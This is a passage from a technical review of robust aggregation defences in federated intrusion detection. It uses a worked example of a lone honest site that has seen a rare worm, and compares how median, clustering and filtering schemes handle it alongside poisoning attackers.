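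Unlike an honest site, an attacker has a reason to disguise its update. Attackers who could alter their training procedure and kept their updates close to the shared model got past every defence in the study. Krum strengthened some attacks, because when it selected the poisoned update, it discarded all the honest ones. The experiment is six years old and used pictures of planes, but an honest site with a new malware family is in much the same position as the site with the WOW photographs.

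*Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021), the nearest early study on security data, did not include a site that was the only one with a given malware family. It used traffic from nine internet-connected devices, including doorbells, cameras and a thermostat, recorded both clean and while infected with the botnets Mirai or BASHLITE. Eight sites each held one device's traffic, and the ninth device was used to test detection on unfamiliar equipment. All nine devices had BASHLITE traffic and seven had Mirai, so both families appeared at several sites. The study also gave every device the same share of attack traffic, merged all ten kinds of attack into a single label, and did not report recall for individual families.

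The study does show how much the choice of rule depends on the attack. With eight honest sites, plain averaging gave the best F1. But a single malicious site could ruin it, for instance by multiplying its gradients by −15, which produced a detector that gave the same answer for all traffic. The median did best overall once some sites were malicious, though Rey and colleagues still considered it far from robust enough. When one site flipped all its labels, the median's F1 averaged 90 per cent over 45 runs but fell to zero in the worst. With three such sites, the average was around 14 per cent. Plain averaging handled label flipping better than any of the robust rules.

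### Rare attacks under the median and privacy noise

In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured detection separately for each type of attack under a robust rule, the coordinate-wise median. They divided 175,341 records from the UNSW-NB15 dataset among ten sites and used the median to combine the sites' updates. They also added differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a site sends. During training, each site limits the gradient from each record to a maximum length and adds random noise. A smaller value of the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection.

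Noise should hurt rare attacks most, because only a few records teach the model to recognise them. Tory and colleagues suggest that the median then makes this worse. Their hypothesis, which they call "geometric indistinguishability", is that noise scatters the honest updates that carry a rare attack until they overlap with malicious ones, so a rule that suppresses outliers suppresses both.

Without privacy noise, the detector reached an F1 of 0.954. At $\varepsilon=1$, the strictest setting, F1 fell to 0.738, and the ratio of the lowest detection rate for any attack type to the highest fell from 0.750 to 0.205. The detector caught 20 per cent of worms and 52.5 per cent of shellcode at this setting. At $\varepsilon=3$, it caught between 80 and 100 per cent of worms.

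Some of the original damage came from poor tuning. With a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step), F1 at $\varepsilon=1$ was 0.007. It rose to 0.738 only after Tory and colleagues reduced the learning rate to suit the noise. From the first result alone, a reader would have concluded that privacy and robustness cannot coexist.

The study's headline numbers are weaker evidence about site 7 than they appear, because Tory and colleagues split the data evenly, so every site drew from the same mix of attacks. A median of ten sites that have all trained on worms is very different from a median in which only one has. They chose this split to isolate the effect of noise. They expect uneven data to worsen the results, which is plausible given the arithmetic above, but they did not test it.

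They also reported detection by attack type only under the median. In a preliminary comparison with plain averaging, Krum and the trimmed mean, they reported only overall F1, so the results don't show how much of the loss at $\varepsilon=1$ the median caused and how much the noise would have caused under plain averaging. The ratio of 0.750 without noise suggests the median did limited harm when all the sites shared the same threats.

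The worm figures rest on only five samples, too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, so "20 per cent" means that one worm was detected. (The paper calls five the total for the class, but the percentages it gives beside the class sizes imply about 17,500 records in all, a tenth of the dataset, which is consistent with a test set.) The worst-to-best ratio is unreliable for the same reason. If worms were the worst class at $\varepsilon=1$, a ratio of 0.205 implies a detection rate of about 98 per cent for the best class, and detecting one more worm would have doubled the ratio to 0.41.

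The effect of malicious sites is stranger still. Tory and colleagues write that attacks further reduced the ratio. Their own table gives these values for the standard neural network:

| Privacy | No attack | 20% of sites flip labels | 40% flip labels | 20% send noise | 40% send noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.763 | 0.774 |
| $\varepsilon=3$ | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.581 | 0.484 | 0.509 |
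| $\varepsilon=1$ | 0.205 | 0.393 | 0.408 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

The ratio never falls under attack, and in several cases it rises a good deal. The text seems to mistakenly compare attacked runs of this network with an unattacked run of a second network, whose ratio at $\varepsilon=3$ was 0.516. Poisoning probably did not usefully improve rare-attack detection. The ratio also rises when the best class gets worse, and with only five worms it can jump by chance.

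The second network, which Tory and colleagues call the Cortical Memory System, routes the input past some of its layers so that common attacks do not swamp the signal from rare ones. At $\varepsilon=3$, it detected shellcode better in all five scenarios, by 6.5 percentage points on average. Without privacy noise but with 40 per cent of sites flipping labels, its worst-to-best ratio was 0.551, well below the standard network's 0.829. It may be worth developing, but nobody has shown that it can learn to detect a threat seen at only one site when the sites' updates are combined by median.

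### Bucketing and mixing

Robust rules work best when honest updates resemble one another. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that existing defences are designed to pick a representative update, which may not exist when the sites' data differ. Their remedy, bucketing, makes the inputs more alike before the robust rule runs. The server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages.

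With ten sites in five random pairs, site 7's pair averages 0.5 and the other four pairs each average 0, so the median is still 0. If three sites have the worm, the shuffle puts them in three separate pairs two times in three. Three of the five averages are then 0.5, and so is the median. Otherwise, two of the three sites share a pair and the median is 0. Over many rounds the median averages 1/3, slightly more than the plain mean of 0.3. Without bucketing, the median would be 0 every time.

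Pairing sites also weakens protection. A malicious site can corrupt its whole pair, so three malicious sites can control three of the five pairs, whereas the median of ten separate updates can withstand four. Larger groups help the lone site only by removing the defence. With two groups of five, the median is the average of the two, so site 7 gets its full 0.1, but a single attacker can again move the model anywhere.

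Rey and colleagues tried an earlier version, called resampling, on their device traffic. The server replaces each update with the average of $s$ randomly drawn updates, using every original exactly $s$ times. With $s=2$, site 7's update would contribute to at most two of the ten averages, and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end would remove both. In their tests, resampling before this trimmed mean improved detection when all sites were honest. With malicious sites present, the combination mostly performed like trimming only one value at each end. They concluded that resampling offered too little to be worth using in such a small federation, though it might help in a larger one.

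Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, itself included. With ten sites and $f=2$, each average covers eight updates. Each ordinary site averages eight zeros and stays at 0. Site 7 averages its own 1 with seven zeros and drops to 1/8, so the median of the ten averages is 0. If three sites have the worm, only seven zeros remain, so every ordinary site must include a 1 in its average and rises to 1/8, which is then also the median.

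| Sites with the worm | Mean | Median | Pairs, then median | Mixing, then median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 in two rounds of three, otherwise 0 | 0.125 |

Both remedies reduce the number of reports the median requires from five to three ($f+1$). This helps once a threat has begun to spread, but it does not help the first site to record the threat.

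### When the plain mean does better

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* explains that the plain mean has an advantage under label poisoning because false labels alone can shift a poisoned site's gradient only by a limited amount.

Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest site's gradient and the honest average, $A$ the largest such distance for a poisoned site, and $\delta$ the share of poisoned sites. The mean's lasting error is of order $\delta^2A^2$, because each poisoned site has only a small weight. A robust rule's error depends on $\xi$ instead, because the rule may discard honest sites, and it loses more the more unusual those sites are. When each site holds a class that no other site has, $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. The errors then compare as follows, leaving out constant factors.

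| Rule | How it works | Order of error | At $\delta=0.1$ | At $\delta=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | averages everything | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.01\,\xi^2$ | $0.09\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | drops extreme values | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $0.56\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.02\,\xi^2$ | $9\,\xi^2$ |
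| Centred clipping | shortens updates far from a reference point | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.1\,\xi^2$ | $0.3\,\xi^2$ |

The same paper's definition of robustness also gives a rare threat little protection. A rule is "$\rho$-robust" if its output always lies within $\rho$ times the largest honest deviation from the honest average. If a share $\delta$ of the sites is malicious, no rule can achieve a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, as long as that figure is under 1. Suppose one site in ten is malicious and site 7 is the only one of the nine honest sites with the worm. The honest average is 1/9, and site 7 lies 8/9 away from it. The smallest possible $\rho$ is 1/8, so the permitted error is 1/8 of 8/9, or 1/9, which equals the distance from the honest average to zero. A rule can therefore output zero, erasing the worm, and still meet the strictest achievable standard of robustness.

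The experiments used nine honest sites and one that flipped its labels, with handwritten digits and small colour photographs as data. When the data was spread evenly, the mean did noticeably worse than the robust rules in the simplest model. When each site held a single class, every rule did worse than a federation with no attacker, but the mean did best. The trimmed mean failed outright with neural networks, probably because, as with the worm output, trimming removes the only site that pushes the model towards a given class while the others push it away.

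That arrangement is close to a federation in which each threat appears at only one site, though with images instead of network traffic. Rey and colleagues found the same advantage for averaging under label flipping on real device traffic, even when every site had an equal share of attack traffic. But a server can seldom be sure that an attacker will only change labels, and their test with gradients multiplied by −15 shows how plain averaging performs when an attacker does something else.

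One compromise is to cap the length of each update and then average. A site whose honest update fits under the cap keeps its full weight, so site 7 would still contribute its 0.1. An attacker could no longer send a gigantic update, but careful poisoning would still be possible. When Wang and colleagues tested such a cap, an attacker who did nothing more than train on mislabelled images could still plant the false label gradually over repeated rounds.

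### A detector that benefits from suppression

In some detectors, the server should suppress the site with the worm. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) describes FLANDRE, a system that learns from unlabelled traffic. Each site is a gateway that records the traffic of nearby devices. The sites jointly train a neural network that maps normal traffic into a small sphere, and the detector flags any flow that lands outside it.

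This works only if the training traffic is normal. If a device is already infected, its gateway records the malware's traffic along with everything else, and the model learns to treat it as normal. When only one of the ten sites has the worm, that site's update is the most likely to make the model miss the worm at the other nine. Labeled flows from that site would train the model to detect the worm as an attack, but the same flows without labels have the effect of a false report that the worm is harmless, even though the site is honest.

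Kamiguchi and Nishio therefore use the dilution of minority data as a defence and add a filter. After some initial rounds, the server measures how far each site's model has moved from the previous shared model. It fits two bell curves to these distances to divide the sites into a near group and a far group, then averages only the near group's models.

The experiment included 100 sites. About 20 had infected devices, and malware made up half of the data at each of those sites. The table gives F1 scores on three datasets.

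| Training | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, no malware | 0.973 | 0.831 | 0.876 |
| Pooled data with malware | 0.925 | 0.797 | 0.590 |
| Federated, no filter | 0.948 | 0.779 | 0.630 |
| FLANDRE | 0.969 | 0.838 | 0.823 |

Dilution alone helped on two datasets and hurt slightly on the third, so most of the improvement came from the filter. On ToN_IoT, the method performed especially well when fewer than half of the sites had infected devices. The scores are somewhat inflated because Kamiguchi and Nishio took the best F1 from each training run, which an operator could not identify without labels. But they did this for every method, and FLANDRE's scores varied less during training than the other methods' scores.

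The simulated sites all drew their normal traffic from the same pool, so malware was the only systematic reason for a site's model to move far from the others. Real gateways also differ in their normal traffic. An IT support firm's remote-administration traffic could put its model in the far group with those of the infected sites. The filter discards the far group in every round, even if none of the devices is infected. Kamiguchi and Nishio leave differences in normal traffic to future work.

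## Grouping sites by the similarity of their updates

FLANDRE's filter sorts sites only by how far each site's model has moved, so it cannot separate two sites that move equally far in unrelated directions. Many other defences compare the updates with one another, group the sites by similarity and include only some groups in the average. Grouping shows only which updates are alike. To judge which sites are honest, a designer has to assume something about how malicious sites differ from honest ones, and designers have made opposite assumptions.

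### What to compare

Comparing whole updates is the simplest method, but it can miss both a real worm and a careful forgery. A detector may have tens of thousands of parameters, and a rare threat may change only a few of them, so ordinary variation in the rest can hide the change.

A server can instead compare only the last layer of the network, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into scores for "benign", "flood" or "worm". Training on worm examples acts most directly on the weights behind the worm score, so the last layer gives a fair idea of which labels a site has been using. A third option is to run every site's model on the same inputs and compare the activations, the values that the inner layers compute along the way. For that, the server needs some inputs to run. (RADAR, a scheme for intrusion detection, clusters the scores that sites give one another's models.)

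The usual measure of difference is cosine distance,

$$d(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

which is 0 for two updates in the same direction, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. It ignores length. An attacker who multiplies an update by a thousand leaves its cosine distances unchanged, so a defence based on them needs a separate limit on size.

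Suppose all ten sites take a shared step of length 1, which comes from training on floods and scans. Each ordinary site adds a step of length 0.5 in its own direction. Site 7 adds a step of length 2 towards recognising the worm. Sites 9 and 10 collude, and both add the same step of length 2 towards a false rule. If the different added steps are at right angles to one another and to the shared step, the distances are as follows.

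| Pair of sites | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary sites | 0.2 |
| An ordinary site and site 7 | 0.6 |
| An ordinary site and a colluding site | 0.6 |
| Site 7 and a colluding site | 0.8 |
| The two colluding sites | 0 |

Site 7 and the attackers are equally far from the ordinary sites. The only difference is that each attacker has a close neighbour and site 7 has none.

The distance depends heavily on the size of the worm's step. At length 1, site 7 would be only 0.37 from the ordinary sites, and at length 0.5 it would be geometrically indistinguishable from them. Shortening the step has the same effect for a false rule, so an attacker who accepts slow progress can keep a malicious site's updates close to those of ordinary sites.

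### How density-based clustering treats a lone site

K-means, the best-known clustering method, requires the number of clusters in advance and assigns every point to one. Density-based methods group points in crowded regions and leave isolated points out. DBSCAN, the older of these methods, puts any point with enough neighbours within a fixed radius in a cluster, merges overlapping neighbourhoods, and labels the remaining points "noise".

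HDBSCAN replaces the fixed radius with a hierarchy. García-Sáez, Ruiz-Villafranca and colleagues, in *Hybrid clustering-guided federated learning for robust intrusion detection*, chose it because sites with very uneven data form some tight groups and some loose ones, and one radius rarely suits both. It starts by finding each point's core distance $c$, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is large in sparse regions. It then measures the separation of two points $a$ and $b$ as

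$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b) = \max\{c(a),\; c(b),\; d(a,b)\}$$

so that points in sparse regions count as far from everything. Next, it links all the points and removes the links in order, longest first. When the points fall apart into pieces, a piece survives as a cluster if it has at least a chosen minimum number of members. Members of smaller pieces become noise. From the resulting tree of clusters, HDBSCAN keeps those that last over the widest range of densities.

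In the example, with $k=1$ and a minimum cluster size of two, all ten sites stay connected until the algorithm removes the links of length 0.6. They then split into the seven ordinary sites, the colluding pair, and site 7 on its own. The algorithm treats the pair as a valid cluster, tighter than the honest one, and site 7 as noise.

Noise here means only that a point has too few close neighbours. When a threat seen at only one site dominates that site's update, the update meets this condition by definition. The consequences then depend on how the server uses the label.

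### Trusting the crowd or distrusting it

FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published in 2022, relies on most sites being honest. The server computes cosine distances between the sites' whole models and clusters them using HDBSCAN. It sets the minimum cluster size to just over half the sites, or six if there are ten, so at most one cluster can form. The server discards the models outside that cluster, shrinks any remaining update that is longer than the median, averages them and adds a little random noise to weaken any remaining poisoning.

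A hierarchy suits this comparison because whole models differ very little. If the shared model in the example has length 10 and is at right angles to all the steps, the distance between two ordinary sites drops from 0.2 to 0.0025, and the distance from an ordinary site to site 7 from 0.6 to 0.02. A fixed radius that works for comparing steps would therefore not work for comparing whole models.

FLAME keeps the seven ordinary sites and removes both attackers, but it also removes site 7, the honest site with the worm. It would still remove the sites with the worm if two more honest sites had it, because it keeps them only when there are at least six. Six is the majority that the median requires, and twice the $f+1$ reports needed to prove that at least one came from an honest site when $f=2$.

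FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018 to defend against Sybil attacks, treats very similar updates as suspicious. In a Sybil attack, one attacker controls many identities. Those identities share a goal, so their updates should be unusually alike, whereas updates from honest sites with different data should differ more.

The server adds up each site's updates over all the rounds so far and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ (one minus the cosine distance) between every two totals. Let $v_i$ be site $i$'s highest similarity to any other site. To protect an honest site that happens to resemble an attacker, the server multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ whenever $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$. Each site then gets the weight

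$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} s_{ij}$$

and the server divides all the weights by the largest one. Finally, it replaces each $\alpha$ with $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1, which pushes most weights to one extreme or the other.

If the sites in the example keep sending the same kind of update, the two colluding sites have a similarity of 1 and get a weight of 0. Site 7's highest similarity is 0.4, which the adjustment reduces to 0.2, so its weight is 0.8 and becomes 1 after the division. Each ordinary site has a similarity of 0.8 to the other ordinary sites, so its weight is 0.2, which becomes 0.25 after the division and 0 after the last step. FoolsGold therefore excludes all seven ordinary sites along with the attackers, and only site 7's updates change the shared model.

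The example is a harsh test of FoolsGold because its ordinary sites are much more alike than FoolsGold's designers expected. Suppose instead that every honest site adds a step of length 2 in its own direction, as site 7 does. Any two honest sites are then 0.8 apart, and FoolsGold gives all eight full weight while still removing the two attackers. FLAME, however, now has no large group of similar honest sites to rely on, and the closest group in the federation is the two attackers.

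| Federation | Sites | FLAME | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sites alike | Seven ordinary sites | kept | 0 |
| | Site 7 | rejected | 1 |
| | Colluding pair | rejected | 0 |
| All honest sites different | Eight honest sites | no majority group | 1 |
| | Colluding pair | closest group | 0 |

Fung and colleagues' tests of FoolsGold included one on KDD Cup 1999, an old network-intrusion dataset, in which each honest site held a single class of traffic. That arrangement suits FoolsGold and resembles a federation where each threat appears at only one site.

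When site 3 records the same worm as site 7, however, the two honest sites start sending nearly identical updates, and in the varied federation FoolsGold cuts both sites' weights to zero. FoolsGold thus penalizes sites for corroborating each other, although corroboration is the best evidence a server can get from updates alone. An attacker who could see site 7's update could also copy it, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, and so remove site 7's influence. An attacker with no accomplices gets the same full weight as a single honest site.

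A federation of real companies probably falls between the two versions of the example, with a core of similar sites and several unusual ones. Neither assumption fits it well, and the server cannot easily determine which is closer to the truth because it cannot see the data.

### DeepSight and the variety of a site's data

DeepSight, by Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), tried to improve on judging groups by their size. It assumes that an attacker who wants to plant one false rule trains mostly on examples of that rule, while an honest site trains on a broader mix. If the server can estimate how varied each group's training data were, it can keep an unusual group with varied data and exclude one with narrow data.

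The estimate comes from the last layer. For each output $i$, such as "flood" or "worm", the server adds up the absolute changes in the weights and bias behind that output. Call the sum $E_i$. The server converts the sums to shares,

$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

and counts how many outputs have a share above a threshold, which is the largest share multiplied by $1/P$ for a detector with $P$ outputs (or by 0.01 if that is larger). A high count suggests that the site trained on many kinds of traffic. If a site's count is below half the median count, the server marks its model as suspicious.

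Suppose the detector has five outputs, for benign traffic, floods, scans, password guessing and worms. The threshold is a fifth of the largest share, so an output counts if its $E_i$ is more than about 45 per cent of the largest $E_i$.

| Site | Benign | Flood | Scan | Password | Worm | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Site 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
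| Attacker with only invented worm traffic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With seven ordinary sites, plus site 7 and two such attackers, the median count is 4. DeepSight's threshold is half the median, or 2, so it flags the attackers but not site 7.

The server then uses HDBSCAN to cluster the sites separately by the shares $C_i$, by the cosine distances between the changes in their last layers' biases, and by their models' responses to random inputs. To measure the responses, it divides each site's output scores by the shared model's scores and averages the ratios over many inputs. Sites that trained on similar labels should shift the scores in similar ways, and because the inputs are random, the server does not need to collect traffic. A final HDBSCAN run combines the three results. If the server has marked a third or more of the models in a cluster as suspicious, it discards the whole cluster,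 including any unmarked models. It limits the size of the remaining updates.

This is the first rule discussed so far that could clear site 7 for a sensible reason. A company that has recorded a worm still has everyday traffic, which its update will reflect. But if site 7 is a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attacks, nearly all its traffic may come from the worm, which would give it a count of 1, like the attackers'. Meanwhile, attackers who mix invented worm flows with ordinary traffic get a count of 5. Attackers can easily supply varied data, since any network has them, so DeepSight mainly catches those who do not know about it or do not bother to mix in ordinary traffic.

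FLAME and DeepSight both tested their defenses on traffic from internet-connected household devices. The attackers tried to make the detector accept traffic from the Mirai botnet as normal, and both papers report that the defenses stopped them with almost no loss of accuracy. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like, so the honest sites trained only on normal traffic. No honest site had a malware family of its own, so the tests could not show how the defenses would treat such a site.

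FLAME has been less effective against more recent attacks. In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it against Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that hides in parameters which honest training rarely changes. On small colour photographs, the attack succeeded 7 per cent of the time when all sites had similar data and 52 per cent when each site had only two of the ten classes. An honest site would naturally store what it has learned about a new worm in parameters that other sites rarely change, so a filter that gave those parameters more weight would be more likely to reject site 7's updates.

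### Three recent filters

Lyu and colleagues proposed GeminiGuard, a defence that checks the updates twice. The server first describes each site by its model's weights, the sum of its cosine similarities to the other models and the sum of its straight-line distances from them. It runs K-means on these descriptions, picks the number of clusters that separates the sites most cleanly, and drops any site too far from the centre of every cluster. It then runs the remaining models on 50 of its own examples and compares their activations across several layers. If $\bar d_i$ is the average difference between site $i$'s activations and those of the other sites, the site's weight in the average is proportional to $\exp\!\big(1/(\tau \bar d_i)\big)$, where $\tau$ is an adjustable constant. With $\tau=1$, a site with an average difference of 1 gets 37 per cent of the weight of a site with 0.5.

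The first check may be less likely than HDBSCAN to reject site 7. K-means can put a lone site in its own cluster, at distance zero from the centre, so the site passes. The second check depends on the 50 examples. If none of them contains the worm and site 7's model treats everyday traffic normally, its activations may look much like the other sites', and so may the activations of a model with a well-hidden backdoor.

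GeminiGuard kept the success rate of five backdoor attacks to about 1 per cent or less on two image datasets and one of tweets, under five kinds of uneven data. On the colour photographs, with two classes per site, accuracy under three untargeted attacks was between 62.5 and 62.9 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for plain averaging with no attack. These are strong results, but Lyu and colleagues did not use security data or count how many honest updates the filter dropped. With 100 sites holding two of ten classes each, about twenty sites held each class. The filter could therefore have dropped quite a few honest updates without much change in overall accuracy, because updates from other sites with the same classes could make up for them.

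*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026), which targets intrusion detection, starts from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The server clusters the updates with DBSCAN, using a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of two points, and discards the outliers. It then weights each remaining update by $\exp(2s)$, where $s$ is the update's cosine similarity to the geometric median of the remaining updates.

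The description is unclear about whether the server clusters the updates themselves or their similarities to the geometric median. In the example, the similarities are about 0.9 for the ordinary sites and about 0.5 for site 7 and the attackers. That gap is within the clustering radius, so clustering the similarities puts all ten sites in one cluster and admits the attackers. If the server instead clusters the updates by pairwise cosine distance, site 7 is an outlier and the two colluding attackers form their own cluster. The text keeps only the main cluster, which would exclude the attackers, but the pseudocode keeps every update that is not an outlier, which would admit them. Even if site 7 passes the filter, the weighting gives it less than half the influence of an ordinary site.

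Alkazaz tested FedSecure on two collections of traffic from internet-connected devices, CIC-IoT2023 and ToN-IoT. The tests simulated 100 sites, with ten taking part in each round. The comparison below uses CIC-IoT2023's 34 classes or similar settings, with some sites flipping labels. A smaller $\alpha$ means the classes are spread less evenly across sites.

| Setting | FedProx | Krum | FedSecure |
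|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$, no attack | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| $\alpha=1$, 40% malicious | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| $\alpha=0.1$, no attack | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| $\alpha=0.1$, 40% malicious | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

In the hardest setting, an F1 of 0.70 is a large improvement on Krum's 0.43, though Krum is a weak baseline on uneven data even with no attackers. That setting is also harder than it looks. With 40 of 100 sites malicious and ten drawn at random each round, attackers outnumber honest sites in about 15 per cent of rounds. Alkazaz acknowledges that poisoned updates can form the main cluster when attackers approach a majority.

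Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 30 per cent of sites malicious, the paper reports that FedSecure reaches an F1 of 0.80 after 98 rounds, but a separate test of the same setting gives 0.752. It also reports that Krum reaches 0.80 in this setting after 167 rounds, although Krum scored only 0.64 at the same $\alpha$ without any attack. The paper describes its results as averages over five runs, yet lists a systematic evaluation over several runs as future work. An independent replication would help resolve these inconsistencies.

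These experiments did not deliberately give any site a threat that no other site had. They split each class among all 100 sites in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. At $\alpha=0.1$, two random examples of a class come from the same site about one time in ten, whereas examples of a single-site threat would always come from the same site. Alkazaz also did not count how often the filter rejected honest sites, but concedes that it could wrongly discard behaviour that is "genuinely benign but atypical".

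In one test with $\alpha=0.1$ and no attackers, F1 was 0.848 with the weighting alone, 0.761 with the filter alone and 0.842 with both. This suggests that most of the gain on honest data came from giving less influence to sites that differ from the rest. Doing so can raise average scores because the common classes dominate the average and the unusual sites pull the model away from them. A federation that tuned its defence by overall F1 would therefore favour settings that put site 7 at a disadvantage.

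SecureDyn-FL adds the history of each site. Soomro, Ur Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, have a trusted auditor fit a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell curves, to the updates. The auditor blends each round's fit with the previous one so that the clusters change slowly. For each site, it then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the centre $\mu$ of the site's cluster,

$$M_i = \sqrt{(\Delta_i - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\Delta_i - \mu)}$$

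where $\Sigma$ is the cluster's covariance matrix, which records how much the parameters vary and how they vary together. The auditor also records how much $M_i$ has changed since the last round. It accepts an update if its length, its distance and its change in distance are all within limits, gives it less weight if it is moderately outside them, and rejects it if it is far outside.

Mahalanobis distance measures deviations relative to the normal spread, so it assigns a large distance to a site facing a threat that no other site sees. If the ordinary sites' values for the worm parameter have a standard deviation of 0.02, site 7's change of 1 is 50 standard deviations out. The same change in a parameter with a standard deviation of 0.5 would be only two standard deviations out.

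The check on history can also cast suspicion on site 7. Its distance jumps on the day the worm arrives, and Soomro and colleagues treat a large jump as a possible sign of manipulation. An attacker who has sent the same moderate poison since joining shows no jump. If the worm stays, site 7's distance steadies after a round or so, but by then the warning about the worm is late, and the distance may still be over the limit.

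The tests used traffic from the same nine devices Rey and colleagues studied, divided among 20 sites. In one scenario, half the sites had only benign traffic and the other half had only attack traffic. These are some of the accuracies in that scenario. FL-Defender is an earlier scheme that compares last-layer updates.

| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FL-Defender | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
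| None | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| Benign relabelled as attack | 0.986 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.960 |
| Attack relabelled as benign | 0.926 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.981 |
| Updates scaled up | 0.464 | 0.460 | 0.966 | 0.982 |

When attackers relabelled attacks as benign, the trimmed mean and FL-Defender both had an F1 of zero, so their models classified everything as benign. Plain averaging again did better than both against false labels, but its accuracy fell to 0.46 both when attackers scaled up their updates and when they all sent the same poisoned update.

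SecureDyn-FL did well in every row, but the evidence has gaps. Soomro and colleagues assume that attackers don't collude, though one of their tests has malicious sites send identical updates. They compare SecureDyn-FL with rival intrusion detectors using convergence curves they generated from the rivals' published final accuracies. Ten sites shared the attack traffic in the scenario above, so no honest site was the only one with a particular malware family. The scores measure how well attack traffic was distinguished from benign traffic and don't include recall for individual families. Honest sites that the auditor wrongly flagged appear only in curves that plot false alarms against detections. The paper attributes those curves to a KDD Cup dataset that its description of the experiments doesn't mention, and they don't show how often the auditor would reject site 7.

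### A separate model for each group

A server can train a model for each group it finds instead of discarding groups. García-Sáez and colleagues do this, clustering twice, in a system designed to handle honest differences between sites.

Each site first clusters its own traffic with a light version of K-means, then sends the server its model and the size, centre and spread of each small cluster. From the second round on, the sites group together traffic to which the model gives similar scores. The server then runs HDBSCAN on the small clusters from all the sites. Each site joins the "family" that contains most of its small clusters, not counting those that HDBSCAN labels noise. To stop sites from repeatedly switching families, the server keeps a site in its current family as long as enough of its clusters still fit there.

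Each family's expert model is the average of its members' models, weighted by how much data each member has. The server also averages all the sites' models into a fallback model, which it sends to any site without a family.

Comparing pieces of a site's traffic works better for site 7 than comparing whole updates. Its floods and scans look like other sites', so it joins the ordinary family even if HDBSCAN labels its worm cluster as noise. Its update then enters the family's average, and the worm parameter rises by 0.1, as under plain averaging. But a malicious site can write whatever summary gets it into the family it wants to harm, and this method doesn't stop its poisoned update from entering that family's average.

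García-Sáez and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.957, 0.985 and 0.912 on three datasets of device traffic at $\alpha=0.1$. They give their largest improvement over standard methods as 19.9 per cent in one part of the paper and 12 per cent elsewhere in the paper. They used the same kind of random split as FedSecure and did not reserve any threat for a single site. A site labelled noise still contributes to the fallback, so there are no rejections of honest sites to count in the usual sense.

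Grouping sites into families works for the IT support firm and the bank, because a family of support firms and a family of banks can label remote-administration traffic differently. But malicious sites can take over a small family more easily. Two malicious sites would be a minority among ten sites but a majority in a family of three.

Separate models don't help the other sites detect the worm. Suppose the worm dominates site 7's traffic so thoroughly that all of the site's small clusters are noise. The server doesn't penalize site 7 for this. It trains the family expert on the other nine sites, which have never seen the worm, so the expert's worm parameter stays at 0. It also averages all ten sites into the fallback, where the parameter rises to 0.1. The nine sites receive the expert, while site 7 receives the fallback, which is the only shared model with any trace of the worm.

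## Testing updates on data the server holds

GeminiGuard runs the sites' models on 50 of the server's own examples, but only to compare the models with one another. If the server also has reliable labels for its examples, it can check whether a model's answers are right. A small, trusted, labelled collection like this is called a root dataset, or validation set. The server can score each site's model on it and drop those that do badly, or it can train a model of its own on the root dataset and give more weight to sites whose updates resemble its own. Both methods give the server evidence from outside the sites' updates, but only about the kinds of traffic in the root dataset.

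### Dropping models that raise the error

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proposed two versions of the scoring method. For each site $i$, the server builds the next shared model twice, once with the site's update (model $A_i$) and once without it (model $B_i$). It runs both on the root dataset and computes one of

$$E(A_i) - E(B_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(A_i) - L(B_i)$$

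where $E$ is the error rate and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The loss on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A positive difference means that the update made the shared model worse. The server removes the $c$ sites with the largest differences, where $c$ is the largest number of malicious sites it expects, and combines the rest.

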